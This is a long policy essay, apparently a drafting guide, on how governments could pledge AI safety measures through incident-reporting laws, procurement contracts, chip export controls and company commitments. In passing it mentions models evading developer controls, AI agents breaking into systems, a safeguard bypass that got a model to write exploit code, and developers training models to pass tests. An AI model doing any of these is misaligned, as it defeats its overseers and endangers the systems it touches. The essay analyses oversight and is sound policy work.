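A government could send the clause below through the channel. Its numbers are illustrative. A government unsure whether its legislature would pass the law should reword the first paragraph as a promise to introduce it.

> (1) By 1 January 2028 we will have in force a law on AI incidents that binds every company that trains, offers or runs in our country an AI model trained with more than 10^24 operations. (2) The law will require these companies to monitor their AI agents, keep the logs for one year, and report a serious incident to our national AI office within 72 hours of having reason to suspect it, or within 24 hours if it threatens life or critical infrastructure. (3) A serious incident occurs when an AI agent enters a computer system without its owner's permission, when a model evades its developer's controls outside a test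 designed to provoke this, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a company finds that someone has used its model in an attack on critical infrastructure. This applies whether the model was in training, under test or in public use. (4) The office will have at least 50 technical staff, paid for by fees on the companies, and the power to inspect records without the company's consent. A company that conceals an incident or knowingly files a false report will face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. (5) Within 24 hours of receiving a report, we will tell your government about any incident that has affected, or is likely to affect, systems in your territory. We may withhold source code, weights and details that would help an attacker, but not the time of the incident, the systems affected or the steps taken to stop it. (6) Each year we will publish the number of incidents reported,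 the number we learned of by other means, the inspections we carried out and the fines we imposed. (7) If the law is not in force on 1 January 2028, we will explain why within 30 days. Until it is in force, we will pass on whatever companies tell us voluntarily, and say that they did so voluntarily.

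## Writing a pledge around government purchasing

A reporting law like the one in that clause may take years to pass, and it binds only companies within the state's jurisdiction. Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can write many of the same duties into a contract. A ministry in Lisbon, for instance, can refuse to buy from a Californian developer that will not agree to report incidents.

Governments can make fuller pledges about purchasing than about any other policy tool, because they choose what to buy, write the terms and can check what they receive. These pledges often need no new law. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US federal government, published a first draft of a standard AI clause in March 2026. It issued the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language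 Model Procurements* (2026).

GSA could also withdraw the clause just as quickly. The agency adopted it as a deviation from its own regulations, which lasts until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A pledge should therefore specify how long the government will keep its purchasing terms.

The law also limits what a government buyer may demand. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and judges blocked the order because they thought it went beyond his purchasing powers. European Union law requires contract conditions to relate to the thing being bought, which excludes demands about a supplier's general corporate policy. A European ministry can ask for tests of the model it is buying, but probably not of models the developer keeps for its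 own use.

### What the contract has to settle

The drafter must first decide which purchases the pledge covers. GSA's clause applies when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a "material feature" of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. It doesn't cover contractors that use AI only in their own back offices. It also applies only to GSA's purchases, so a pledge that relied on it would miss whatever the armed forces buy for themselves. A pledge could instead cover every public body that buys access to a model above a compute threshold, and list the exemptions.

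Current practice is weakest on safety conditions. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 and M-25-22. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" uses, such as those affecting people's rights or safety, before deploying them, and to assess and monitor their effects. Agencies can waive these requirements. The second, on buying AI, bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Neither covers national security systems.

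GSA's clause is also mostly about data. Suppliers must keep government data apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. Some terms are closer to what would belong in an international pledge. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must provide a means of human oversight and report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours. They must also warn the agency within seven days of a change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. None of these terms would require a developer to check whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

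European public buyers can choose to use model contract clauses, which a network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight, and a lighter version covers other systems. Britain relies more on questions than on fixed terms, and a 2024 Cabinet Office note gave officials optional wording for asking bidders whether they use AI. All these texts are meant to protect the buyer and the people its systems affect, so a government that pledged only to apply its existing terms would be promising little about frontier risks.

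The buyer's own tests are the best evidence that a supplier is complying. Under the GSA clause, the government can run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias. The contract gives an American agency access that the law does not, but only to a product it has already bought. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also let the government keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests.

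Paperwork is less reliable, especially when the government buys through a middleman. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors can use attestations and existing audit material to show they have vetted their subcontractors, but remain responsible even for models they do not control. Writing about the March draft, the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its only agreement with the AI developer might be a click-through contract it cannot negotiate. A safety promise from that company would reveal very little about the developer, so the developer should have to sign the safety terms itself.

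A pledge also has to deal with suppliers that breach their contracts. Under the GSA clause, the American government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the supplier's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order. The bigger problem is that agencies come to depend on their suppliers. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, it gave itself until 30 September to finish. An agency that needs seven months to replace a model will not suspend it over a minor breach such as a late incident report. A pledge should therefore provide for a second supplier and for modest penalties that officials would be willing to use.

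### How much the money matters

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO (2025)). The contracts ran for two years (Bowden (2025)), so each company could earn at most about $100 million a year on average.

Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the relative size of its award depends on the date of the comparison. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about $68 billion a year.

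| Anthropic's revenue | Whole $200 million ceiling as a share | $100 million a year as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, actual: $4.59 billion | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026, annualised: $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised: $68 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned as much as the award's ceiling in about 26 hours. The award was only one contract, but Anthropic's prospectus puts all its government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The Pentagon's exclusion of the company will have lowered that figure.

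The ratio leaves out several reasons a company might still want government work. A military contract reassures banks and hospitals choosing a supplier. Staff clearances and approval to run on classified networks take a long time to get, and they keep competitors out. The prospectus warns that the government's attitude to Anthropic could also affect its commercial customers and partners.

Terms written for government can also spread to other customers. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars the federal government bought. Manufacturers fitted much of the required equipment to their ordinary cars because building one kind of car was cheaper than building two, and the first national safety standards for new cars, in 1967, drew on GSA's. An AI developer, however, can fairly easily configure a separate model for one customer, and Anthropic had already made a government version,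 Claude Gov. Terms that apply only to such a version would not help other users, so a drafter who wants the standards to spread should write conditions about the underlying model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the United States tried to use its purchasing power to make a company remove limits on its model. In February Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera. The Pentagon had reportedly insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth barred the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies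 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon later asked some contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The statute behind the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements on AI safety, had prompted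 the exclusion. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute also required malicious intent.

The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

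The Pentagon has a serious argument. An elected government can reasonably claim the right to decide how its forces use a lawful tool, and commanders cannot plan around software that may refuse an order during an operation. The court accepted evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The Pentagon could have met much of that concern by buying from another supplier. It went further and interfered with its contractors' choices, though it could reply that a refusal inside a contractor's system is just as dangerous.

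National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. GSA's March draft would also have limited suppliers' restrictions, by giving the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barring models from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. It also required suppliers to warn the government if they weakened their guardrails. GSA dropped the sweeping licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

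The dispute is the best available evidence of how much influence government purchasing has over AI companies, and it is mixed. Anthropic did not give way, even to the largest military buyer in the world. It claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would be at least ten times the value of its contract, though this is a litigant's own estimate. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, although it might have risen faster without the exclusion. A smaller company with fewer private customers might have dropped its limits. Accepting safety terms would also be a much smaller concession than the one the Pentagon wanted, since a developer can share test results without giving up a principle.

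A government could therefore keep a pledge to "use public purchasing to shape AI" by making a supplier remove its safeguards. The pledge has to specify whether the government will push suppliers to strengthen their safeguards or weaken them. It should also allow the government to decline to buy from a supplier whose limits don't suit its needs, but not to punish the supplier for keeping those limits.

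### Buying together

If $200 million matters little to Anthropic, Estonia's spending on AI will not matter much either. No group of states appears to have bought frontier AI services jointly, though European countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC programme. The Pentagon said in 2025 that it was working with GSA to use the whole US federal government's buying power.

Governments could become a significant customer by pooling their purchases. As a rough estimate, suppose they pay $30 a month for each employee who uses an AI model. A group buying for one million employees would spend $360 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A group buying for ten million would spend $3.6 billion, or about 5%, which a company would notice. European governments together employ more than ten million people, but they would have to agree on a supplier, or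 at least on terms.

Smaller groups would gain mainly by sharing work. The Pan American Health Organization has run a joint vaccine fund since the late 1970s. Its members, many of them small countries, pool their orders and rely on common quality standards, so Belize does not need its own laboratory to judge every manufacturer. Ten governments buying AI could likewise share a team of testers and a set of safety terms. A developer might well accept those shared terms even if it would ignore separate drafts from each small country.

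Large groups of buyers do not always get the terms they want. By November 2021 the European Commission had signed vaccine contracts worth €71 billion for EU members, according to the European Court of Auditors. Member states still had to agree to cover some of the manufacturers' liability for side effects, because other governments wanted the same vaccines. Governments buying from frontier AI developers could face the same problem, because those developers also have many other customers.

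National preferences would also be an obstacle. Under GSA's clause, suppliers must favour American systems as far as they can and disclose whether they have modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements. A developer that changed its model to suit a group of European buyers might have to report the change to the US government. Joint terms would be easier to accept if they required tests and reports rather than changes to the model's behaviour.

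### A specimen clause

The numbers below are illustrative. An EU government might have to limit the incident duty in paragraph 2 to the model it is buying.

> (1) From 1 January 2028, every new contract under which our ministries, agencies or armed forces buy access to an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations will contain the safety terms in Annex B. We will keep these terms in use until at least 2033. (2) The model's developer must sign the terms, even if we buy through another company. The terms will require the developer to give our national AI office access for testing at least 30 days before we start using the model, to tell us within seven days if it weakens a safeguard, and to report within 72 hours of discovery if any of its AI agents enters a computer system in our country without permission. (3) The office will run its own tests before first use and once a year after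 that, and will not accept the developer's assurances in place of a test. (4) If a developer breaks the terms, we will cut our payments to it by 5% until it complies, and end the contract if it has not complied within 60 days. We will suspend use at once if lives are at risk. We will keep a second supplier for every essential service. (5) We may decline to buy a model because of its developer's limits on use. We will not press a developer to remove a published safety limit, or bar our contractors from using its products because it keeps one. (6) Each year we will publish the terms, the number and total value of contracts with and without them, every exemption and the reason for it, and every penalty. For classified contracts we will publish only the totals. (7) We will accept test results from any government that has made this pledge, and will let it join our purchases.

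## Writing a pledge around chips, computing power and model access

Every frontier developer needs chips and electricity months before it has a model to test or sell. Governments can measure both, and some can withhold them. By contrast, a purchasing contract binds only developers that want the sale, and only for the models they sell. Anthropic, for example, released stronger models after the Pentagon excluded it.

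### Why states can count compute

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run together for weeks or months at a few large sites. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because officials can detect large training sites by their heavy power use, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and compute can be counted in operations.

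Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can control them without restricting the chips in phones or cars. He also expects training sites to become harder to hide. If past growth continues, a training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about the power demand of a city of a million people.

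### Who holds each lever

Several state levers act on compute or on the finished model, and different authorities hold them.

| Lever | Who holds it | What a state could promise | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export licences | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | To refuse chips to sites that fail published conditions | Smuggling and home-grown chips |
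| Reports of large training runs | Any state where developers train | To require notice and check it | Developers report their own figures |
| Training licences | The same states, mostly after passing a new law | To prohibit unlicensed runs above a threshold | Runs just below the threshold |
| Data-centre permits and grid connections | Often regions, cities and grid operators | To attach reporting conditions to new sites | Existing sites and sites abroad |
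| Orders blocking access to a model | The United States for its own developers, on uncertain authority | To use published criteria and give notice | Models whose weights are already public |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues American export licences. Since October 2022 it has tried to keep the best chips out of China, but the rules on which chips can be sold there have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules, and that summer it let sales resume. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the much stronger H200 case by case. According to Bessent, China then ordered few of them. Washington could therefore promise how it will treat H200 licence applications, but not how many H200s China will buy or whether Chinese developers will keep relying on American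 hardware.

Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still rent them in another country. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to restrict this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access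 To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The 12 million figure corresponds to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. It could complete a run of 3 × 10^24, roughly the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, in 2024, in about four months. The rule therefore blocks rented frontier runs but not rented runs of DeepSeek-V3's size.

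The rule also depends on who the customer is, not on how it trains or tests its models. A pledge that relied on it would cover keeping compute from Chinese companies, but not the safety of American or French training runs. The host country can fill some of that gap. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

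President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and operators to report very large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the European market will pass 10^25 operations. Ansari points out that the American, European and British systems all relied on figures from the companies, with no independent technical way to check them. A government could improve on this by requiring the data centre's operator to report the same run separately. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing.

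None of the main AI powers requires a licence to begin a training run. Belfield suggests introducing this requirement gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually wait for approval. They would also have to meet security standards for protecting model weights, accept audits of their data centres and pass independent tests before release. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training.

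Belfield thinks the burden would be small because only a few companies can attempt such runs, and only once or twice a year. Critics worry that officials with a veto could protect established companies or suppress open research, and Ansari treats both as real risks. The proposal assumed that Biden's reporting order would remain as the first step. An American president who now wanted to promise licensing would first have to ask Congress for a law.

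National governments often have even less control over permits and grid connections. Texas, where new data centres faced a pause in August 2026, runs most of its own electricity grid, largely outside the reach of federal regulators. A president who promised other governments a halt to new data centres there would be promising something that other people decide. Local officials also tend to focus on electricity bills, water and noise, so they may approve a site that worries AI researchers and block a harmless one. A government that does control permits could require large new sites to report training runs, but it should not rely on electricity meters to detect them. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for the method.

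### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has also blocked access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

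Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had arrived at 5:21 pm that day without specifics of the security concern. On 26 June, a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company had addressed the risks that led to the shutdown. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

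Besides the rule on military-intelligence uses, Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had regularly used such private letters to restrict chip exports to China, as Just Security notes, but it had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

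Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

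The power behind the order has limits. The order covered only foreign nationals, so a developer that could check nationality in real time could keep selling at home during the next order. Harvard Law Review also notes that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, so a developer that publishes its weights may escape the power altogether. No government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

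Commerce also never publicly explained what would have justified the order. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Kessler replied that the government makes its own assessments, but a foreign government has no way to compare the two accounts.

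The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce ended the dispute by dropping the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. Another developer limited a launch to trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. His remark suggests that companies have more reason to comply with the voluntary testing arrangements than the text alone gives them, at least while the threat remains credible.

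That threat depends on letters to individual companies. The November rule removed the Biden administration's general control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States could still promise other governments that it will block a dangerous release, but it should add that no court has yet approved its method. It could more dependably make promises about its own conduct, such as publishing its criteria, giving a company written reasons and warning allies before it cuts off their access. Axios noted that losing the models weakened the cyber defences of allies who had no say in the decision.

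### Making chip supply conditional

The November rule uses export licences to keep compute from a rival, while Belfield would use them to spread safety rules. His Secure Chips Agreement follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to most other states unless international safeguards apply to it. Members of his agreement would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that the state regulates frontier training properly. A state that failed could fix its rules and apply again.

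The agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number and records its owners. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. If a chip went missing, the last registered owner would be responsible for it. Later, chips would carry hardware that reveals their location or limits how many a user can connect. States would have a continuing reason to comply because chips become outdated within a few years, so no country could rely on a stockpile for long after leaving.

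Belfield anticipates three objections. The first is that controls encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and he answers that existing controls already do so. The second is that states without frontier developers may resent a two-class system, as many resent the nuclear treaty. He concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could object. The third is that China may see the agreement as hostile. He replies that the controls in force when he wrote cut China off completely, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

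Washington has since weakened that last argument by showing that it will sell some access for money. It offered China H200s in exchange for a 25% cut of the sales and did not ask Beijing to regulate frontier training. The United States could still make access to its newest chips conditional.

The proposal is nevertheless well suited to pledges, because each chip-producing state would be making promises about its own licensing decisions. The Netherlands, for example, could promise to set conditions on its exports of chip-making machines without waiting for any AI developer to act. A promise from one producer would do less if the others kept selling, so a government could make its pledge take effect only when the others adopt the same conditions.

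### What the hardware can do now

Some proposals for AI agreements assume that chips can report or block forbidden training by themselves. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and graded their readiness from published studies. The methods available today mostly rely on people and paperwork. They include cloud billing records, physical inspections, trade data that may reveal smuggling routes, export controls, and cloud companies' ability to suspend a customer. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. However, nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work.

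The technology for checking a chip's location is close to ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. One study that Ansari cites estimates that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for under $1 million over several years.

The methods that an ambitious treaty would most need are the least developed. Leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that count their own training operations in a way the owner cannot alter, and the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034. There is no working prototype of a system that requires several governments to approve a run before the chips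 will start. A government could therefore promise a chip registry, inspections and research funding by 2028, but it should not promise tamper-proof metering by then.

Ansari adds that states have reason to act soon, because new hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make the best chips, and China is spending heavily to build its own supply. It is uncertain how long that concentration will last, since experts disagree about how far behind Chinese chip makers are.

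### Why a compute pledge is not a capability pledge

A government that keeps every training run in its country below 10^26 operations limits how much compute each run uses, but not how much performance developers get from each operation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been falling about threefold a year, with a plausible range of roughly twofold to fivefold.

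If the cap is C operations and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years can match one that originally took C × g^t operations. The table uses g = 3 and a more pessimistic g = 6.

| Years after the pledge | Equivalent run if efficiency rises threefold a year | Equivalent run if it rises sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
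| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^29 |

After two years, then, a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would have needed 9 or 36 times as much compute when the government signed. To hold capability at the original level, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or to 2.8 × 10^24 in the sixfold case. The lower figure is slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The cap would then restrict many companies and perhaps some universities, which would remove the main advantage of limiting compute, that only a handful of companies use so much of it.

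Belfield wants compute thresholds to rise over time so that they keep covering only the largest models. That makes sense for deciding who must report, since officials have limited time, but a cap meant to limit danger would have to fall. A drafter should decide which purpose a threshold is for, because a single threshold cannot serve both for long.

A fixed cap would still slow developers down. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is sixteenfold in two years. If that trend continued and efficiency grew threefold a year, a developer without a cap would reach 144 times the starting level after two years, against 9 times with the cap. This calculation assumes that the cap would not change the pace of research. The cap might slow research, because researchers need compute for experiments, or speed it up, because capped developers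 would have more reason to economise.

### Smuggling, small models and compute after training

Smuggling weakens any pledge that relies on export licences. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips to China the year before, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks at 40% of peak speed. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion small. He also thinks random audits would catch a frontier-sized cluster because it needs so many chips. His argument is partly convincing, since smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers. But a registry that starts with new sales would miss many of the chips already abroad.

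Smaller models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and use its answers to train a much smaller one, a method called distillation. The small model may fall below the threshold even though its teacher was above it. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. The best response is to count more of the compute behind each model. California's law already includes later training in its 10^26 total, and a pledge could also include the compute used to train any teacher model. Counting the teacher's compute would not help if the teacher came from a foreign company that reported nothing.

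Developers could also divide one run among several cloud providers or across the internet. Start-ups have split training across continents for models with up to ten billion parameters. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and Ansari's sources are unsure whether the method can keep up with frontier training. A rule that counts a customer's total computing use across all providers would make splitting harder, but the providers would have to share customer data.

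A training cap also does not limit the compute a model uses when it answers. Many models now give better answers if they can reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. A company could therefore keep its training run under the cap, then use a lot of compute afterwards to get results the cap was meant to prevent. A government could respond by regulating all large data centres, regardless of what they compute, but this would also affect ordinary services such as search and translation. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whom Ansari quotes, calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so she expects fixed thresholds to fail.

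She is right that a threshold alone should not decide what is dangerous. It is more defensible for officials to use the threshold to choose which developers to examine first, then use test results to decide what to do next. A pledge should therefore let officials test a model below the threshold if they have evidence that it can do something dangerous.

### A specimen clause

The clause below would suit a government that has frontier developers and controls chip exports. An American president could probably offer paragraphs 4 and 5 under existing powers, but would need Congress for the first three. A government without chip exports could offer the reporting duties alone. The numbers are illustrative.

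> (1) By 1 January 2028 we will have a law in force that requires every company to notify our national AI office at least 30 days before it begins a training run in our country that it expects to exceed 10^25 operations. The total will include the compute used for later training of the same model and for training any model whose answers it learns from. (2) The law will also require data centres that can perform more than 10^19 operations a second to submit their own reports of runs above this threshold. The office will compare the two sets of reports and may inspect either company. (3) Each year the office will review the threshold and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it. It may also test a model below the threshold if it has evidence of a dangerous capability. (4) From 1 January 2028 we will license exports of advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad only if its operator identifies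 its customers and reports runs above the threshold to its own government. We will publish the number of licences we grant and refuse, and every confirmed case of smuggling. (5) If we restrict access to a model made by one of our developers, we will apply published criteria and give the company written reasons. We will notify your government at least 48 hours before your citizens lose access, unless the delay would endanger lives, and review the restriction every 14 days. (6) This pledge covers the compute that developers use and the steps we will take. We do not promise that models trained below the threshold will be safe.

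## Adding the companies' own signatures

Norway has no frontier developer and exports no advanced AI chips, so its government can do very little about a training run in California. Anthropic can make a promise about that run that covers its customers in every country. This makes it attractive to have companies sign alongside governments, as they did with Norway and eight other states in the Paris declaration of November 2026. Governments had already collected company promises three times.

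### Three sets of promises

President Biden announced the first set of voluntary commitments by AI companies in July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) counts eight commitments on safety, security and trust. These included "red-teaming" (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights and reporting what a model can and cannot do. Some called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that the companies did not specify who would audit them or hold them accountable.

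Two clauses in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limited the promises further. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's current best. A company could therefore release a less powerful model with a new dangerous skill, and those commitments would not apply to it. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not say in which country. Congress has passed no such law, but a company could argue that the EU's AI Act ended its promises.

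The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and two companies from the United Arab Emirates, so the promises covered developers that no single country's law could reach. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which uses "will" as its main verb. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company considers a risk intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and consults outside evaluators only "as appropriate".

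*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories to the White House accord of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier sets but not this one. The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

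| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 16 by 2024, mostly American | 16 at launch, from six countries | 6, all American |
| Strongest verb | "commit to" | "will" and "commit not to" | "believe" and "should", then "committed" |
| Outside check | External red-teaming, by nobody in particular | Evaluators "as appropriate" | An external auditor that the company picks |
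| How it ends | When similar regulation takes effect | Companies may change their approach if they publish reasons | No end date |

None of the three names anyone who can punish a breach.

The accord's wording is the weakest. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, says any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. He found "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes another sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than Martin's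 account suggests.

Some press reports made the accord sound stronger than it is. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, wrote that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts in their development process. The published text calls only for an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators earlier in September, and Altman had agreed to them, but the accord does not include that promise.

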